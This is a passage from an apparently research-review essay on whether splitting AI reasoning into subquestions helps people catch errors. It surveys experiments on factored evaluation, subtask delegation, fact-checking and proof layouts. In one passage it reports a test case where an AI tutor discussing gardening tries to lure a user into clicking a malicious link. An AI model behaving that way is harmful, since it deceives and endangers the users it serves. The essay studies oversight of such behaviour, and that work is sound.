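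Someone also has to combine the subanswers, and each combination can introduce an error. Liao and colleagues give an example where a user wanted the 15 states with the most bridges, along with each state's national rank by the average age of its bridges. The model identified the right subtasks but picked the 15 states first and then ranked them only against one another. A state with the 20th oldest bridges in the country could therefore appear as number 3. Each subtask is correct on its own, so an evaluator would find the error only by checking the order in which the model combined them.

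Splitting questions didn't make the database queries more accurate. GPT-4o answered 90% of 100 questions correctly when it wrote each query directly and 86% when the researchers told it to split questions by default, a difference that was not statistically significant. With a smaller model, splitting fixed five wrong answers, introduced six new ones, and took more than three times as long.

### Ten steps at 95% each

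As EleutherAI, an AI research group, notes about factored cognition, the final answer is valid only if every step is correct. If a solution has n necessary steps, and each is independently right with probability p, then

P(all steps right) = pⁿ

If a solution has ten steps, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The solution therefore has about a 40% chance of containing an error. For a 95% chance that all ten are right, each step would have to be right about 99.5% of the time.

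By this arithmetic, splitting helps if it makes errors easier to catch. If an evaluator catches and corrects 90% of wrong subanswers and never makes a right one wrong, the error rate per subanswer falls from 5% to 0.5%, and the chance that all ten are right rises from 0.60 to 0.95.

But the joins need checking too. If the model combines the ten subanswers two at a time, there are nine joins. If each join is also right 95% of the time and nobody checks them, they are all right with probability 0.95⁹, or 0.63. The chance that the whole tree is right is then 0.95 × 0.63, which is 0.60 again. And if one tree in ten also lacks a necessary subquestion, the chance falls to 0.54. (Prose reasoning has to combine its facts as well, so not all of these joins are an extra cost of splitting.)

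Real steps are rarely independent. If each of ten steps is right 95% of the time, the chance that all ten are right can be anywhere from 50% to 95%, depending on how often errors occur together. It is 50% if no solution contains more than one error, because the ten 5% risks then add up. It rises to 95% if the steps always fail together, as when the model misreads the problem and gets every step wrong.

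Errors tend to cluster in some models. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running total while looking up one number at a time. They edited the record of earlier turns to contain more or fewer mistakes, and the models made more new errors when the record contained more old ones. When errors cluster like this, raising a model's average step accuracy to the tenth power underestimates its chance of a flawless ten-step solution. But accuracy also fell as the record grew longer, even when it contained no mistakes, so an estimate based on the first few steps would be too high.

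Models that reason at length before each answer were not affected by their earlier mistakes, and the best of them had per-step accuracy far above 95%. GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps of this task in one go. *LEAD* (2026) concludes that long, repetitive tasks like this one must be split to get stable results, because small errors otherwise build up even when every step is easy.

Separate contexts can stop a model from copying an earlier mistake, but only if the information passed between them doesn't contain that mistake. In *MoE-Context* (2026), a model retried problems after a failed attempt. It repeated the old wrong value in 26 of 30 cases when it could see that attempt, and in 5 of 30 when the attempt was hidden. In all five, a short note about the failed attempt still contained the wrong value. Hiding the notes as well eliminated the copying. But hiding text can't remove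 a misconception the model already has, so the same error could still appear in several subanswers written in separate contexts.

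## Can people judge an argument one piece at a time?

Splitting a question helps evaluators only if they can tell which pieces are wrong, and the evidence that they can is thin. In the main experiment, people who each saw one step of an argument rejected nearly all the false claims, but also more than half of the true ones. In another experiment, people who saw an AI's subquestions and subanswers accepted more of its wrong verdicts than people who saw only the verdict.

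### Three ways to divide the work

In whole-tree review, one person sees the original question with all the subquestions and subanswers. In single-step judging, many people each see one step, and a rule combines their verdicts. In independent answering, people answer the subquestions themselves, and a person or a model combines the results.

Suppose the bus tree says that 154 people need 3 buses. A whole-tree reviewer can check that line and compare the whole tree with the problem. A single-step judge sees only that subquestion and the answer "3", and estimates how likely the answer is to be right. Someone answering independently sees only the subquestion, and should write 4. The proposed answer can't sway them because they haven't seen it, but they have to solve the step themselves and may make mistakes.

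If the tree leaves out the 14 adults, a reviewer who sees the whole tree has enough information to notice the omission. A judge who sees a single step can notice it only if that step is checking whether the subquestions are enough to answer the original problem. Someone who independently answers "How many buses do 140 pupils need?" will correctly write 3, which appears to confirm the wrong price.

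### Ought's film reviews

Ought tested single-step judging in an experiment published in January 2020. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that they were at least 90% confident was true or at least 90% confident was false. The expert then argued for the claim, even if it was false, using subclaims and short quotations. A second expert, who had also read the review, added quotations to undermine each step.

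The judges never saw the review. Some saw one subclaim with the quotations for and against it, and estimated how likely the subclaim was to be true. Others saw the main claim with its subclaims and rebuttals, and estimated how likely the main claim was to be true if every subclaim was true. This second task is much like the sufficiency test that Weir and colleagues used.

Ought accepted a claim only if every step in its tree passed. This rule makes false claims easier to reject, because judges have to catch only one bad step. But it also makes true claims easy to reject, because the chances of passing each step multiply. Trees with two levels had 4.2 steps on average. If the verdicts are independent, judges who passed 80% of sound steps would accept only about 39% of sound trees of that size. To accept 80% of those trees, they would have to pass about 95% of sound steps.

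At least four people judged each step. To combine their estimates into one verdict, Ought took a chosen percentile of the estimates and passed the step if that percentile was above a threshold. With the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, for example, a step passed if roughly three quarters of its judges thought it more likely true than false.

The analysis covered 2,722 judgments and 49 trees, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. When people saw only the claim, they did no better than chance. Their median estimate was 50% for both true and false claims, so they couldn't have been relying on what they already knew about the films.

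Results for two-level trees depended heavily on the percentile and threshold. In the table, precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, and recall is the share of true claims that the method accepted. The last column is calculated from the published figures.

| Percentile and threshold | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st, 23% (best fit) | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.38 |
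| 1st, 29% | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| 25th, 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| 50th, 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.09 |

Rejecting every claim would have given an accuracy of 0.51. With the best settings, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones. But Ought chose those settings after seeing the data, to get the highest recall with a precision above 0.8, so the method would probably do worse on new trees.

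In the best settings, the precision came from using the 1st percentile of the estimates, which is almost the lowest one. Each tree received about 32 judgments, and a single sceptical judge could get it rejected. Estimates for the same step varied widely. Most steps had an average estimate above 50%, even when the expert considered the claim false, so a rule based on the average estimate would have accepted more false claims.

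Ought's results don't show that a second level of subclaims helped. Trees with only quotations under the main claim reached an accuracy of 0.65 with their own best settings, and the judges who assessed main claims in two-level trees could see somewhat more text. The claims also weren't a random sample, since Ought's staff wrote them and aimed for ones that a two-level tree would support well.

The experiment seems to have had little direct follow-up. Evans (2020) summarised it on an online forum in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*. The researcher Wei Dai later commented there that the results did not seem very conclusive and asked whether there had been any more. When someone else asked whether anybody was still researching factored cognition, Ought's chief operating officer, posting as jungofthewon, was not sure of any work outside Elicit, Ought's own software.

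### What the judges missed

Ought lists nine false claims that the method accepted when it used the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, although the published precision implies eight. Ought found that in eight of the nine, judges did not notice that key evidence was missing. Eight of the nine also contained a step that was still too complex for judges to assess reliably.

One false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had reached the world even though China had banned the film. The tree had four subclaims:

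- The reviewer emphasises the film's political statements about Chinese history.
- The reviewer emphasises its criticism of Chinese Communism.
- The reviewer describes its politically charged reception.
- The reviewer is excited that the film is spreading despite the ban.

None of the four subclaims states that the reviewer was excited about the spread of the political message, though readers can easily conclude this by combining them. The reviewer actually wanted people to see the film's artistic treatment of history, so all four subclaims can be true while the main claim is false. The expert who wrote the rebuttals couldn't point out the missing evidence, because rebuttals had to be quotations from the review, and the review contains no statement that evidence is missing. Ought suggested letting experts write rebuttals in their own words.

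The judges of this step saw all four subclaims, so single-step judging did not hide the gap, but they still didn't notice it. In other cases, judges missed the error because they lacked context. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists, and it was supported by quotations in which the reviewer called the characters "kids" and "brats". The reviewer was describing immature adults, one of them a college graduate, but the evidence for this was scattered through the review and hard to fit into a short quotation.

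The method also rejected 12 true claims. Mistakes by the experts who wrote the claims and trees contributed substantially to eight of these rejections. The evidence was ambiguous or indirect in six. For example, a review might spend two paragraphs describing scenes that make a film avant-garde without using the word, and a few short quotations can't convey that.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) makes a related point about using people to supervise AI research. Splitting a task helps as long as each subtask is easier to judge than the whole, but some subtasks will still require judgements on which experts disagree. Uncertainty about different subtasks can also be correlated, which makes the verdicts hard to combine. In the film experiment, for instance, if a quotation is ironic and every judge takes it literally, adding more judges won't help.

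### When people answer the subquestions

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested a method they call subtask delegation, which is close to independent answering. GPT-5-mini split each question into about nine subtasks, answered them and rated its confidence in each answer. People had to supply their own answer to any subtask with a confidence rating below 80%, and could comment on the others. GPT-5-mini then combined everything into a final answer.

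Other participants either saw the model's two most likely answers with short explanations or worked without its help. The comparison used 122 questions on which the model's confidence was relatively low. The model by itself got 46 of them right and 76 wrong. Each question received about three responses in each condition.

| Help | Correct when the model was right (46 questions) | Correct when the model was wrong (76 questions) |
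|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| Model's top two answers | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| Subtask delegation | 35.8% | 20.5% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that showing people the model's answers led to overreliance, because the answers helped significantly only when the model was right. When the model was wrong, 61% of responses adopted one of its two answers, and only 22% of those were correct (the second suggestion was sometimes right). But people who saw the suggestions did no worse on these questions than people without help. The difference between the gains, 17 points when the model was right and 5 points when it was wrong, could also be due to chance.

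The paper also says subtask delegation showed no such pattern because people didn't see the model's answers. The results section describes the subtasks that way, but the methods section and appendix say each subtask displayed the model's proposed answer. Perhaps only the final answer was hidden. If people could see the subanswers, their task was closer to reviewing a tree and filling in some blanks, so the experiment can't show what happens when people answer independently.

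The scores for subtask delegation are also weak evidence about human judgement, because the model answered most of the subtasks. Only about 20% required a person's answer. For reading questions about long stories, only 0.5% did, and a majority vote over the delegated answers was as accurate as the model alone (62.5%).

Subtask delegation failed most strikingly on 17 questions about deception, getting all of them wrong although GPT-5-mini had answered 14 correctly before splitting them. Each question was about whether an AI was behaving suspiciously in a conversation or a record of its work as an agent. In one case, an AI tutor discussing gardening was trying to get a user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini split the case into ten subtasks on topics like weeds and groundcover plants, and none was about whether the tutor was suspicious. Participants could see the original question, but they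 were answering questions about the subtasks, so even someone who spotted the problem had no obvious way to answer the original question.

These 17 questions explain much of the method's low score. Excluding these questions, the published results imply an accuracy of 25% for people without help, 31% for people with subtask delegation, 33% for people with the top two answers, and 30% for the model alone.

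Subtask delegation worked best when people could look up each piece separately. On 20 questions that required a chain of facts, the majority answer with delegation was right 55% of the time, compared with 45% for people without help and 30% for the model. People answered nearly half of the subtasks for these questions. On 12 graduate-level science questions, which often required combining several constraints at once, the majority answer with delegation was right only once, compared with six times for people without help.

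### Subquestions for fact-checkers

Research on fact-checking gives a clearer idea of what a good list of subquestions should contain. In *Generating Literal and Implied Subquestions to Fact-check Complex Claims*, Chen, Sriram and colleagues (2022) asked trained annotators to turn professional fact-checks of political claims into yes-or-no subquestions. The researchers distinguish literal subquestions, which follow from the wording of the claim, from implied ones, which require outside knowledge.

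One Facebook post said that the American politician Nancy Pelosi bought $1.25 million of Tesla stock the day before President Biden signed an order for all federal vehicles to be electric. A literal subquestion is whether the order required that. An implied one is whether the purchase was improper insider trading, which the post suggests but never states.

Claims had on average about two literal subquestions and one implied subquestion. A model trained on these lists recovered 74% of the literal subquestions from the claim alone, but only 18% of the implied ones. When it also received the fact-checkers' explanation, it recovered 95% of the literal subquestions and 50% of the implied ones. The model is old, and current ones may do better, but the result suggests that a list of subquestions can look complete because it covers every phrase of a claim, yet still miss the main point.

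Chen and colleagues also asked people to rate how useful the subquestions would be for judging a claim. The subquestions averaged 3.60 out of 5, compared with 2.88 for lists from an earlier project. However, the raters saw the subquestions without answers and didn't judge the claims, so the ratings don't show that the lists would make anyone more accurate.

The same study tried scoring a claim by the share of its subquestions answered "yes". A claim with two true parts and two false parts is half true under this rule, whereas Ought's rule rejects a claim if any part is false. On a six-point scale from "pants on fire" to "true", the scores differed from the professional verdicts by about one point on average. Some of the errors arose because the subquestions weren't equally important, which is also a problem for Ought's rule.

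The earlier project, *Generating Fact Checking Briefs* (Fan, Piktus and colleagues, 2020), did measure accuracy. Crowdworkers checked 500 claims using either a search engine alone or a search engine and a short list of subquestions and answers. The lists raised accuracy by 10% and reduced the average time from 8.8 minutes to about 7. Student volunteers, who checked 100 of the claims, were 4% more accurate and about 20% faster with the lists.

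The most helpful lists of subquestions came from people who had first read the professional fact-check, so their questions reflected what the experts had found important. An AI system checking a new claim wouldn't have that advantage. Lists written by a model helped less. About 45% of crowdworkers with the human-written lists didn't use the search engine at all, although accuracy was lower without it.

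A good list of subquestions and answers should lead a new reader to the same verdict as its author. Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023), in *AVeriTeC*, used this test to build a dataset of 4,568 real claims. One annotator wrote subquestions about a claim, answered them from the web and gave a verdict. Another person saw only the claim and this list, and gave their own verdict. If the two verdicts differed, new annotators repeated the work, and if they still differed, the researchers discarded the claim.

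Between 24% and 28% of the claims in the final dataset needed a second attempt. Some of these disagreements may have been about the verdict labels, which included "conflicting evidence" and "not enough evidence", rather than gaps in the list. Even so, people who tried to write a complete list often failed to convince a new reader. Developers could test an AI's subquestion tree in the same way, by hiding its final answer and asking someone what they conclude from the subanswers.

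### What one design can show about another

Fan and colleagues' lists helped people research a claim but didn't present an AI's case for a verdict that might be wrong. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (He, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) tested that situation and compared whole-tree review with a form of independent answering. The 233 participants each judged ten claims, each of which split into three smaller facts. For example, one claim about a trade agreement required checking that the agreement was a treaty, that it aimed to extend the trading system to services, and that every member of the World Trade Organization was a party to it.

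Everyone first judged a claim from the same Wikipedia excerpts, then saw the AI's verdict and could change their mind. One group saw only the verdict, and a second also saw the AI's three subanswers. A third group saw both, but only after making their own judgments about the three facts. A fourth did the same and also rated how useful each excerpt was. The AI was wrong about three of the ten claims. The rates below are averages calculated from the published results for each claim.

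| Group | Right verdicts accepted | Wrong verdicts accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 86% | 66% | 0.20 |
| Verdict and subanswers | 86% | 76% | 0.10 |
| Judged the facts first | 80% | 66% | 0.14 |
| Judged the facts and rated excerpts | 74% | 68% | 0.07 |

Showing people the subanswers led them to accept more wrong verdicts and no more right ones. When people judged the facts first, they no longer accepted more wrong verdicts, but they rejected more right ones. For one true claim, the excerpts didn't contain enough to confirm one of the three facts. Half of the people who judged the facts first reached the correct verdict on that claim, compared with 80% of those who saw only the AI's verdict. The people who judged the facts first may have been applying something like Ought's weakest-step rule without being told to.

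He and colleagues conclude that working through the steps can help when the AI's advice is misleading. It helped compared with just showing people the subanswers, but made no difference on average compared with showing only the verdict, because a loss on one wrong verdict offset a gain on another. There were only three wrong verdicts, so the choice of claims could easily have affected these results.

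The conditions otherwise favoured trees. The researchers chose claims that the AI had split correctly, so no subquestions were missing, and all three wrong verdicts came with at least one wrong subanswer. A tree should make such errors easiest to find. The facts were also largely independent, so the experiment doesn't show how people cope when one subanswer depends on another.

The contents of the lists may explain the apparent conflict with Fan and colleagues. Their lists gave people information that those with only a search engine had to find themselves, whereas all of He and colleagues' participants had the same excerpts. A list of subquestions may therefore help by supplying evidence, even if arranging an AI's reasoning as a list does little to expose its errors.

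A single person reviewing a whole tree can't be expected to match Ought's precision of 0.91, which depended on about 32 judgments per tree and a rule that let any one judge reject the tree. That person would probably still make some of the same errors. They could make the same mistake about the film banned in China, since the judges who missed the gap in that argument had the complete list of subclaims. If they could also read the original film review, they would be less likely to mistake the immature adults for high-school students.

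All three designs rely on somebody asking the right subquestions, and the deception questions show that this is a weakness. In whole-tree review, a person can at least reject the answer if they notice that the subquestions don't address the original question. Single-step judging needs a separate step for this check, and independent answering needs a way for people to add a subquestion or answer the original question directly.

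## Do people find errors better in subquestions or in prose?

In the most direct comparison so far, people located injected errors almost equally well in prose and in a list of subquestions. They wrongly reported errors in 5 of 24 correct solutions presented as subquestions and 2 of 26 presented as prose, a gap that could easily be chance. Experiments on mathematical proofs give mixed results, and most of them didn't ask people to find errors.

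### One solution in six formats

Lim and colleagues recruited 50 people in university classes and showed them solutions by GPT-5. The 27 problems were split equally between school arithmetic, factual questions that combine several facts, and logic puzzles. GPT-5 solved each problem six times, following a different prompt each time. With the bus problem, the six formats would work roughly like this:

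- With a direct answer, the model gets no request for reasoning and might reply only "£840".
- In prose, it thinks step by step, from 154 people to 4 buses to £840.
- With a majority vote, it writes several solutions and takes the most common answer.
- With a plan, it first says that it will count the people, divide by 48, round up and multiply by £210, and then does so.
- With subquestions, it lists the smaller questions and answers them in order (this is Least-to-Most prompting).
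- With a template, it looks up a general method, such as dividing a total by a capacity and rounding up, and fills in the numbers.

In the error-finding task, each person saw one problem in all six formats, in random order. Some versions contained an injected error and the others were correct. For each version, people picked the step they thought was wrong, or chose "No error" or "I cannot determine".

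| Format | Errors detected | False alarms | Right step, if they named one | Right step, all faulty solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 25 of 26 (96.2%) | 3 of 24 (12.5%) | 15 of 25 (60.0%) | 57.7% |
| Prose | 22 of 24 (91.7%) | 2 of 26 (7.7%) | 21 of 22 (95.5%) | 87.5% |
| Majority vote | 43 of 46 (93.5%) | 13 of 104 (12.5%) | 30 of 41 (73.2%) | 65.2% |
| Plan, then solution | 23 of 24 (95.8%) | 5 of 26 (19.2%) | 12 of 21 (57.1%) | 50.0% |
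| Subquestions | 24 of 26 (92.3%) | 5 of 24 (20.8%) | 19 of 21 (90.5%) | 73.1% |
| Template | 26 of 27 (96.3%) | 4 of 23 (17.4%) | 12 of 23 (52.2%) | 44.4% |

The last column is calculated from the published counts. The first two columns of results count "I cannot determine" as reporting an error, so some false alarms may have come from people who were unsure.

### Could the differences be chance?

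Lim and colleagues conclude that prose helps people detect and locate errors better than the more structured formats do. But prose had the lowest detection rate of the six formats, though the rates were too close for the order to mean much. The conclusion therefore depends on the results for localization and false alarms.

Of the people who saw a faulty solution, 87.5% identified the faulty step in prose and 73.1% did in subquestions. If the two formats were equally good, a gap at least this large would still occur about 29% of the time (by Fisher's exact test, which treats the judgements as independent). One person chose the wrong step in prose, and two did in subquestions. Another three people with faulty subquestions said they couldn't tell whether there was an error, and nobody said that about faulty prose.

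The same test gives about 24% for the difference in false alarms. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size, researchers would need about 110 judgements of correct solutions in each format, more than four times as many as they had.

If real, a difference of that size would matter in practice. Suppose 100 of 1,000 solutions are faulty. At the rates in the table, readers would flag about 92 of the faulty ones in either format. They would also flag about 69 correct solutions in prose and 188 in subquestions, so two thirds of the flags on subquestions would be false.

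The study by He and colleagues found a similar pattern, in which people rejected more correct verdicts when they judged each fact first. But they did not do so when they only saw the AI's subanswers, which is closer to what Lim's participants did.

Prose has a clearer lead over plans and templates. When people named a step, they chose the right one 95.5% of the time in prose, 57.1% with a plan and 52.2% with a template. Chance would produce a gap this large only about 0.4% of the time for plans and 0.2% for templates. People also did better with subquestions than with plans, but the evidence is weaker because chance would produce that gap about 3% of the time and this is one of many possible comparisons. The experiment therefore doesn't show that adding structure always makes errors harder to locate. Plans may make it harder because the same step can appear in both the plan and the solution.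 If a plan says to round 3.2 buses down and the solution then uses 3 buses, a reader could reasonably blame either line.

### Was it a fair comparison?

Seeing all six versions of a problem probably made the errors easier to detect. Someone who has just read that 154 people need 4 buses will notice when the next version gives 3, without checking the division. This may be why people detected 96.2% of errors even in the direct answers, which were meant to contain no worked reasoning. An evaluator who sees only one solution can't make this comparison. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, where people didn't see the same problem in several formats, readers of plain prose named the right step much less often, and interactive formats worked better than prose.

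Lim and colleagues also didn't test the two formats on the same mix of problems. For the factual questions, they injected errors only into the subquestions and the templates, because they could change a fact cleanly in those formats. The prose solutions to factual questions were therefore all correct, and the only prose solutions with errors were for arithmetic and logic problems. If factual errors are harder to locate, this would have made subquestions look worse.

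The content also varied, because the subquestion prompt repeats earlier results between each new question and its answer, in a note that begins "We already know". The note saves the reader from looking back, but it adds text and can repeat an earlier mistake. People may have been reacting to this extra text rather than to the questions.

Another limitation is that the researchers displayed every format, including prose, as separate steps so that people could say which step was wrong. The study therefore compared two kinds of step-by-step list. This removes one of the main disadvantages of ordinary prose, where an error can be in the middle of a sentence.

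Solutions averaged about four steps across the six formats, and the subquestion prompt allowed at most six subquestions, none of which split further. A reader can keep four steps in mind in either format. Subquestion trees should help most with long solutions, where a reader can check one part without rereading the rest, but this experiment didn't test that. It also used only the 27 of 140 candidate problems that GPT-5 had answered correctly in all six formats, which probably favoured easy problems.

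Rewriting the same reasoning in another layout can separate the effect of form from that of content. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, had a model turn existing justifications into numbered steps and asked AI raters whether the answers were right. The raters' score gives equal weight to right and wrong answers, and to answers that were easy or hard to judge without the justification. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1. The numbered layout changed the score by between −0.047 and +0.037, depending on the model and the type of question. On school arithmetic, it lowered the score for all three models tested.

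This suggests that numbering the steps does little by itself. But numbered steps aren't subquestions, and the raters were AI models. In a separate check with 19 students, the AI raters' verdicts agreed only moderately with the students' (a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level).

### A graph made from twelve solutions

Another experiment, in *Reasoning Consensus* (Parulekar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), compared prose with a graph that combines several solutions. The researchers collected 12 prose solutions to each question from four models. Their system breaks each solution into steps, merges steps that mean the same thing, and shows how many solutions contain each step. The reader sees the best-supported reasoning for the most common answer and for a competing answer side by side.

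Eighteen students each worked on two questions in each of three formats. They had to find the central step behind the majority answer and the step where the two answers diverged.

| Format | Accuracy | Median minutes per question | Median effort (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 prose solutions and a vote count | 82% | 5.1 | 4 |
| Transcript of a debate between models | 79% | 4.4 | 3 |
| Merged graph | 82% | 3.4 | 2.5 |

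Evaluators were as accurate with the graph as with the prose solutions and took a third less time, probably in part because the graph left out much of the text. This helps an evaluator who would otherwise have to read 12 solutions, but most users read only one.

Readers who find where two answers diverge also have to decide which one is right. One question in the paper is whether Alice counts as a relative of Bob under a tax law covering the children of a taxpayer's brother or sister. Eight of the 12 solutions wrongly assumed that Alice was the taxpayer. The graph shows the step where the other four differed, but not which group is right. If all 12 had made the same mistake, the graph would have shown it as a well-supported step.

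### Mathematical proofs arranged in levels

In 1983, the mathematician Uri Leron suggested writing proofs in levels, a structure similar to a reasoning tree. The top level outlines the argument, the next explains how to carry out each part, and lower levels fill in the details. Notes between the levels can explain why the proof takes a particular approach.

One of Leron's examples proves that infinitely many primes leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, as 3, 7 and 11 do. The ordinary version begins by multiplying two numbers that leave a remainder of 1, and the reader doesn't learn why until near the end. The version in levels begins with the plan, which is to assume a complete list of these primes exists and construct a number that must have another such prime as a factor. The multiplication appears at the lowest level, as a fact the plan needs.

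Several education researchers recommended the format, although Leron had written that he knew of no way to prove or disprove its benefits. In *Comprehending Structured Proofs* (2014), Fuller, Weber and colleagues tested the format online with 300 mathematics students from leading American departments. Each student read either the proof about primes or a proof that an equation has no solution except zero. About a third read the ordinary version and the rest the version in levels. All the students then answered questions without looking back at the proof.

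| Question | Equation proof, ordinary | Equation proof, levels | Prime proof, ordinary | Prime proof, levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the better summary | 63% | 76% | 67% | 74% |
| Use the idea in another setting | 61% | 53% | 45% | 38% |
| Say how claims are justified or used | 85% | 84% | 54% | 40% |
| Apply the proof to an example or diagram | 69% | 78% | 91% | 63% |

Only two of the differences were statistically significant. Presenting proofs in levels helped students recognise a summary of the equation proof, but made them worse at applying the prime proof to an example. Fuller and colleagues suggest that students can follow the procedure line by line in the ordinary prime proof, while the version in levels spreads it over several places.

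Interviews with 18 other students support this explanation. Fourteen complained that the proofs in levels jumped around too much. One had forgotten a claim by the time he reached its proof, so he drew arrows between the claims at the top and the arguments for them below. Some liked the summary at the top, but others couldn't understand it until they had read the details. The researchers suspect the summary mainly helps readers who already know the method.

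Having to jump around could also make errors harder to find. In the eye-movement study by Inglis and Alcock, mathematicians often looked back and forth between neighbouring lines, apparently to check whether one followed from the other. Arranging a proof in levels can put those lines far apart. A subquestion tree has the same problem if it shows a conclusion in one place and its reasons in another.

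However, this experiment can't show whether levels help people find errors, because both proofs were correct and nobody had to judge them. Students also answered from memory, whereas an evaluator can usually keep the reasoning in view. The students had little or no experience with the format, and a short description of how it works didn't improve their scores.

### Can structure expose a missing step?

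In *How to Write a 21st Century Proof*, Lamport (2011) makes a stronger claim for a similar format, that it makes false statements harder to prove. Every step has a number and a justification that names the earlier steps it uses. If a justification is complicated, the writer splits it into smaller numbered steps. The last step must be the statement to be proved, with a reason why the earlier steps establish it.

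Lamport demonstrates this on a calculus textbook's proof that a function with a positive derivative is increasing. The proof starts with two points in an interval and ends by showing that the function is larger at the second. When Lamport rewrote it as numbered steps, he found that he could not justify the first step, because the definition of an interval allows it to contain just one point. The textbook also never explained why the last line proved the theorem. Both problems were easy to fix but hard to see in the original four sentences.

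The rule about the last step might help with missing subquestions. In the bus problem, the writer would have to explain why £630 is the cost for the whole school party when the earlier steps mention only the 140 pupils, which would make it harder to overlook the adults. The rule is much like the sufficiency test for subquestion trees, except that the writer has to apply it before anyone else reads the solution.

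Lamport's evidence is his experience of writing such proofs for over 20 years, and much of his argument is about writers catching their own mistakes. An AI system could fill in the last step with a plausible but false reason, such as "the 140 pupils are everyone on the trip". The evaluator would then have a specific claim to check against the problem, which is still better than having none.

Some experimental evidence suggests that a better layout can help people find mistakes in proofs. In *Augmented Proof*, Harriman, Jin and colleagues (2025) gave secondary school students geometry proofs in two columns, the usual classroom layout. One version also organised the information around familiar patterns in the diagram, and students were significantly better at identifying and correcting mistakes with it. This suggests that a layout can help when it matches how the subject is organised, which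 a generic list of subquestions may not do. The result doesn't show that structure beats prose, because both versions were structured.

### Do people prefer the format that works best?

After finishing the tasks, Lim and colleagues asked people which format had been most useful for various purposes.

| Which format was best for | Prose | Subquestions | Plan, then solution | No difference or not sure |
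|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding how the problem was solved | 21 | 6 | 11 | 3 |
| Detecting incorrect steps | 16 | 9 | 6 | 8 |
| Seeing where the reasoning went wrong | 10 | 13 | 5 | 10 |
| Evaluating the solution critically | 6 | 16 | 10 | 7 |
| Feeling confident about whether to trust it | 4 | 15 | 16 | 5 |
| Evaluating AI answers overall | 11 | 11 | 13 | 5 |

The rows don't add up to 50 because some people chose one of the other three formats. Subquestions got the most votes for making errors easy to locate and for helping people evaluate the solution critically. The paper contrasts these votes with the high rate of false alarms on subquestions, and concludes that the formats people prefer aren't the ones that help them most.

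That conclusion fits plans better than subquestions. Plans received the most votes overall, yet people who used them often named the wrong step. Subquestions received only three more votes than prose for locating errors, and people did locate errors well with them. Prose was the most popular choice for detecting errors. Even the preference for subquestions in critical evaluation could be consistent with the false alarms, if the format made people more suspicious of both right and wrong solutions.

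In a separate task, people rated how far they would rely on each solution and how easy it was to understand. Prose scored 4.04 out of 5 for reliance and 4.12 for ease, while subquestions scored 3.52 and 3.28. The researchers had not injected errors into these problems, so trusting the solutions was reasonable. The ratings don't show whether people would also rely more on prose when the solution is wrong.

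Students' preferences also did not match their performance in the other experiments. Fourteen of the 18 students in the study by Parulekar and colleagues preferred the merged graph, which made them faster but not more accurate. In the experiment by Fuller and colleagues, the proofs in levels appealed to 20 of the 101 students who had no introduction to the format and 33 of the 99 who had read a description of its purpose. The second group scored slightly lower on most of the questions.

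## Do interactive views help people find errors?

In the main experiment on interactive views, people who saw a solution in steps or as a graph located injected errors more often than people who read plain prose. The experiment barely tested whether people using the interactive views also rejected more correct solutions. Researchers have mostly tested other interactive systems on how well people understand or steer a model's reasoning, rather than how well they catch its mistakes. Some of these systems hide details until users click, and there is little evidence about how often users do.

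### One solution, four displays

Zhou and colleagues recruited 129 undergraduates at two American universities and excluded four who were unusually fast or slow. Each of the remaining 125 checked ten solutions to school mathematics problems in one of four displays. Nine of the solutions contained an injected error, each of a different type, such as a wrong operation, a bad unit conversion or a missing step. Participants who thought a solution was wrong had to enter which step was faulty.

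One problem asks for the area in square feet of a bathroom that is 10 six-inch tiles wide and 20 long. The sides are 60 and 120 inches, or 5 and 10 feet, so the area is 50 square feet. Suppose a solution wrongly converts 120 inches to 12 feet and answers 60. The displays would show the mistake roughly like this:

- In plain prose, it is in one of several short paragraphs below the problem.
- In stepped text, it has the right side of the screen to itself, and the reader moves between steps with buttons. The problem and a summary of its numbers stay on the left.
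- In stepped pseudocode, it is a line that sets the length to 12 feet, and a panel keeps track of the value of each variable.
- In the graph, an arrow leads from a box for 120 inches to a box for 12 feet, and another leads from there to the area.

| Display | Accuracy | Right step named | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prose | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Stepped text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
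| Stepped pseudocode | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

According to the paper, all three interactive displays significantly beat plain prose on both accuracy and localization, although the difference was barely significant for stepped text (p = 0.047 for accuracy and 0.045 for localization). The interactive displays did not differ significantly from one another in accuracy, so the experiment doesn't show that a graph is better than stepped text. No pair of displays differed significantly in time.

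### How reliable is the result?

The localization scores are the strongest evidence, because someone who calls every solution wrong still has to name the right step to score. The graph's lead of 19 points over prose has a 95% interval of roughly 12 to 26 points if each judgement is independent. Each person made several judgements, so the true interval is somewhat different, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

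The accuracy scores are harder to interpret. Always answering "wrong" would have scored 90%, so they mostly show how often people rejected wrong solutions. If readers of the graph and readers of prose accepted right solutions equally often, the accuracy scores imply that the graph's readers rejected about 13 points more of the wrong ones. In general, the graph's lead in discrimination is

lead = 0.134 + 0.889 × (right solutions accepted with the graph − right solutions accepted with prose)

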